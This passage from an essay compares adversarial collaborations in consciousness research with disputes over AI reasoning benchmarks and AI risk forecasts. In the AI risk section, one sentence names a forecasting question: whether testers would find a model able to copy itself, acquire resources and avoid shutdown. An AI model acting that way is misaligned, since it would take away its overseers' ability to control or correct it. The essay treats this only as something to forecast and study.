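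In the same experiment, Gemini took 100 pairs across in a boat for four, which is a more striking result but weaker evidence than it seems. With a boat that size, the player can repeatedly send two pairs over and have one pair bring the boat back. This keeps every actor with their own agent and takes 197 crossings. Shojaee and colleagues had already said that a boat for four makes the puzzle less suitable for testing planning. Both sides can accept that Gemini solved the puzzle and still disagree about whether that matters.

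### What still depends on the word "reasoning"

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. They did this very accurately in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials to give a precise figure. Lawsen took this as a sign that the models could reason about the puzzle and had only struggled to write out all the moves, and called for tests that "can distinguish reasoning from typing".

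Shojaee and colleagues reply that programs for these puzzles are well known and probably in the training data, so writing one shows little. They compare the objection to a student's complaint about doing integration by hand when software can do it. The teacher already has the answer and wants to see whether the student understands.

Neither side needs to dispute the other's results here. A person might explain long division perfectly and still slip on a 200-digit number, and people could argue about whether that person "can do long division" while agreeing on what happened. The evaluators could record "can state a method" and "can carry out a long method without error" as separate abilities. The models of 2025 could state the method for the Tower of Hanoi but could not carry it out without error beyond about eight disks.

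The Apple team wanted to count following a given algorithm as part of reasoning, and their main evidence was that models failed just as early when given the algorithm. This is a fair test of following instructions for the Tower of Hanoi. It is less fair for Checker Jumping, where the algorithm in the prompt tries each possible move in turn and backs up when it gets stuck, so a model that follows it still has to search for the solution.

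To argue against tools, the team cites the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room", in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook perfectly, without understanding the language. By the same argument, a model that carried out all 255 moves from a given algorithm would not have shown understanding either. It is then hard to see what result on that test would have counted in the models' favour, and nobody had asked the team to specify one beforehand.

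Dellibarda Varela and colleagues suggest that the dispute may be philosophical, about what constitutes reasoning. That seems right about the program for 15 disks, but much less so about the unsolvable crossings or the token limit, questions that people settled.

All these runs used models that are now old. Nobody seems to have published results on the same puzzles for the leading models of late 2026, so it is unclear where those models would fail. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", and GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% on ARC-AGI-3 counts against that view. The adapter condensed long histories, so the score doesn't show that the model could write out 1,023 moves unaided. But whatever stopped Claude 3.7 Sonnet at eight disks doesn't look like a permanent limit on models of this kind.

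### Agreeing before the test

In an adversarial collaboration, people who hold rival theories design a study together and agree in advance what each outcome would be evidence for. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman recommended it as an alternative to "angry science", as the neuroscientist Anil Seth recalls in Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* (2025).

Consciousness research particularly needed it. Seth and the philosopher Tim Bayne counted 22 biological theories of consciousness in 2022, according to Bayne's PsyPost article, *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown*. Researchers mostly tested their own theories. University of Birmingham's *Landmark study puts leading theories of consciousness to the test* quotes a name for this, "the toothbrush problem", because no scientist wants to use someone else's theory.

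The Cogitate Consortium began planning a joint test of two of these theories in 2018 (The New York Times, 2025). According to *global neuronal workspace theory*, which Stanislas Dehaene developed with colleagues, a person is conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a large part in this. According to Giulio Tononi's *integrated information theory*, consciousness is a network's power to affect itself, and the network responsible is probably towards the back of the brain.

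*An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) sets out the plan, and both Dehaene and Tononi were co-authors. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, reports the results. Of the 256 participants, 120 lay in an fMRI scanner, 102 had the magnetic fields of their brains recorded from outside the head (MEG), and 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains.

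Participants looked for a few targets among pictures of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Everyone could see the pictures clearly, so neither side could later blame a missing brain signal on a faint image. Researchers with no stake in either theory collected and analysed the data. For the fMRI and MEG recordings, they used a third of the data to settle their methods and tested the predictions on the rest.

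| What the researchers looked for | Integrated information theory | Workspace theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where brain activity reveals what a person is seeing | Mainly at the back, and adding the front does not help | At the front as well | Both areas revealed the type of picture, but only the back clearly revealed which way a face was turned |
| What happens while a picture stays in view | The back stays active throughout | The front responds briefly when the picture appears and again when it disappears | Some areas at the back stayed active, and the front responded only when the picture appeared |
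| Which areas synchronise | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture lasts | The front and the visual areas, briefly | The measure chosen in advance supported neither theory |

The biggest problem for workspace theory was the missing response when the picture disappeared. None of the 655 electrodes in the prefrontal cortex showed the predicted pattern of one response at the start and another at the end. The same analysis found that pattern in about ten electrodes in visual areas, so the method could detect it. For integrated information theory, the biggest problem was the lack of lasting synchrony at the back of the brain. This evidence was more limited, because only 12 electrodes happened to lie in the relevant early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

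Even with rules this careful and an agreed pass mark, the parties could still disagree about whether a result was a pass. Workspace theory would pass the test of what brain activity reveals only if the front of the brain carried information about which way a picture was turned. In the MEG recordings, a program using prefrontal activity correctly guessed which way a face was turned 35% of the time, when chance was 33%. The difference was statistically reliable, but the signal may have leaked from areas further back in the brain.

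### How the rival camps responded

Ferrante and colleagues divided the discussion of the results among the neutral researchers and the two camps. The neutral researchers listed the failed predictions and declined to name a winner. Tononi's side wrote that the results supported their overall claim that the back of the brain is sufficient for consciousness, but accepted that their prediction about synchrony had failed. The workspace theorists published their own reading of the same data. They could take some comfort from a second measure of synchrony, which the researchers had not chosen in advance but which did show brief links between the prefrontal cortex and visual areas.

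Nobody changed sides, and relations between researchers in the field did not improve much. After the results were first announced in 2023, a public row broke out over whether integrated information theory was scientific at all. Seth's view, published in Nautilus, is that calling the theory unscientific was unwarranted.

Seth also points out that the study tested where in the brain each theory's supporters expected to find consciousness, not either theory's central claim. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that a theorist could change the location and keep the rest of the theory. The philosopher Imre Lakatos described scientists protecting a theory's core in this way, by giving up less important claims around it. He thought this was reasonable as long as the revised theory made successful new predictions. The consortium adopted a version of his approach.

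The study did produce a list of failures that both camps had defined as failures before they saw the data. A workspace theorist can still say that the response to a disappearing picture was never important, but has to explain why the protocol included it. The Apple dispute had no such list. Shojaee and colleagues decided alone what their puzzles tested, and their critics decided afterwards which results to discount.

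The one clear concession came from a much simpler agreement. In 1998 the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet the philosopher David Chalmers some wine that within 25 years scientists would have found how the brain produces consciousness. Koch conceded in 2023 and gave Chalmers the wine. They could agree that the question was still open without agreeing about consciousness.

Later studies have tried to fill some of the gaps. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, plan to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice, where researchers can record from single neurons more freely than in people. Ferrante and colleagues had also asked for a formal way to combine conflicting results. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* describes such a method for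 another set of rival theories. The theorists register their predictions, and a Bayesian calculation then compares how well each theory predicted the results.

### Rival views about the future of AI

People who disagree about AI have tried similar methods. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with very different views of how dangerous AI is. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group, who were experts in the field, gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptical group, mostly people with strong forecasting records, gave 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other's view.

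The participants also looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would do the most to change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On the participants' own estimates, learning the answer would close the gap between the groups by only about 5%, or one percentage point out of 20.

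Part of the reason is that the two groups start from very different probabilities. If both agree that some finding favours "AI will cause a catastrophe" by 8 to 1, the concerned group's probability rises from 20% to 67%, and the sceptics' rises from 0.12% to just under 1%. The gap between them grows from 20 points to 66. A sceptic would need evidence of about 200 to 1 to reach even the 20% at which the concerned group began. Two evaluators can therefore agree fully on how strong the evidence is and end up no closer. Vox's *Why can’t anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024) attributes the remaining disagreement to views about the distant future and about which side has the burden of proof, and no evaluation due by 2030 is likely to settle either.

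In April 2025 two groups published rival views of AI's future. In *AI 2027*, AI takes over AI research and progress speeds up dramatically. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expects slower change, like that brought by electricity or the internet. That July, members of both groups spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years but found none.

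Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* lists points on which the two sides agree. One is that AI systems might match or beat the best people on most existing benchmarks, possibly including ARC-AGI-3, by 2027 or 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor think these benchmarks have poor construct validity, so a model that fixes software problems better than any human on a test may still be unable to replace a software engineer. The *AI 2027* side accepts that there is a gap between scores and usefulness but thinks it is smaller, and regards some tests of AI research skills as important evidence of how soon AI could automate AI research.

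Neither group could use GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% score on ARC-AGI-3 against the other, because both had allowed for it and it was about equally likely under either view (a likelihood ratio close to 1). Narayanan and Kapoor also define the most advanced kind of AI partly by its environment, so the two groups might disagree about whether a system in a laboratory could ever qualify.

The groups said they were working together on measures that would distinguish between the two futures they describe. Neither those measures nor any benchmark that rival camps designed together seem to have appeared yet. Narayanan and Kapoor have started a project called CRUX, which gives AI agents long, realistic tasks and closely studies how they perform. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* explains that a benchmark score can be misleadingly high, but also misleadingly low, for example when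 an agent fails because a website asks it to prove that it is human. Princeton's *Arvind Narayanan introduces CRUX, a platform to evaluate frontier AI capabilities* (2026) lists 17 authors from a range of backgrounds, none of whom wrote *AI 2027*.

CRUX has borrowed one part of the method. Before its second study, the team asked twelve collaborators to predict the results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports that their predictions varied widely, that they had little confidence in them, and that many of the results turned out differently. Recording the predictions was useful because nobody can now claim to have expected the results all along. But predicting what an agent will do doesn't commit anyone to a view of what the result would show. The reviewers had also written papers on the same questions and knew that AI had written the ones they were judging, so a sceptic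 and an enthusiast could both accept the forecasts and still dispute the grades.

### Whether blaming an assumption has a cost

One objection is that agreement in advance doesn't bind anyone, because the losing side can still blame an assumption other than its own theory, as Duhem saw. Workspace theorists could say nobody pays attention to a picture disappearing, and Tononi's side could say there were too few electrodes in the right place.

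But these excuses are not equally good. The prefrontal electrodes responded strongly when the pictures appeared, and electrodes elsewhere responded when the pictures disappeared. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, which looks back on the study, argues that workspace theorists therefore can't blame insensitive equipment. They would have to make a claim about the brain, such as that it broadcasts only changes a person cares about. Researchers could test that claim by asking participants to press a button when the picture disappears. The excuse about too few electrodes is stronger, and researchers could test it with patients whose electrodes are in the right place.

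Our two evaluators could include a similar check. Suppose they write 100 new questions and mix in 20 old ones that the model has answered correctly before. They agree that 80 or more correct answers on the new questions would count against the recall theory, 50 or fewer would count against the reasoning theory, and anything in between would count against neither. If the model gets 19 of the old questions and 40 of the new ones right, the reasoning theorist can't easily blame the harness, because it worked well enough for the old questions. The reasoning theorist could still say that the new questions were harder, unless the evaluators had also agreed to try both sets on people first.

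If the model scores 88 on the new questions and the recall theorist only then suggests a leak, anyone who has read the agreement will notice that the objection is new. This hurts the theorist's credibility, but only if other people are paying attention. The late objection may matter little to someone whose reputation rests on their theory, but it matters more to a law firm deciding whose advice to take next time. Kahneman thought adversarial collaborations were worthwhile even if the adversaries never changed their minds, because other people might change theirs.

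Theorists who expect a wrong prediction to count against them may also take fewer risks. A theorist who helps design the test can offer predictions that matter little to the theory and keep the important ones out of it. The consortium dealt with this partly by having the parties state beforehand how much each prediction mattered. Tononi's side, for instance, gave little weight to what an outside observer can learn from brain activity, because their theory is about the network's effects on itself. Readers could then see that passing that test gave the theory little support.

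It would also be a mistake to make late objections too hard to raise. Lawsen objected to River Crossing after the results were out and wanted to discount them, but the objection was correct. If the Apple team and their critics had signed an agreement before the test and nobody had noticed that six pairs can't cross in a boat for three, a strict rule against late objections would have kept the impossible puzzles in the record. The agreement can reasonably require anyone who raises a new objection to say how to check it, and to accept the original result if the check doesn't support it.

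Time is a more practical difficulty for AI. The Cogitate study took seven years from the first plans to publication, and by then an AI company would have replaced the model being tested several times. But benchmarks are much quicker to run than brain scans, and most of the work in making an agreement is writing down the predictions. Rivals who had done that once could reuse the terms for the next model, with new questions.
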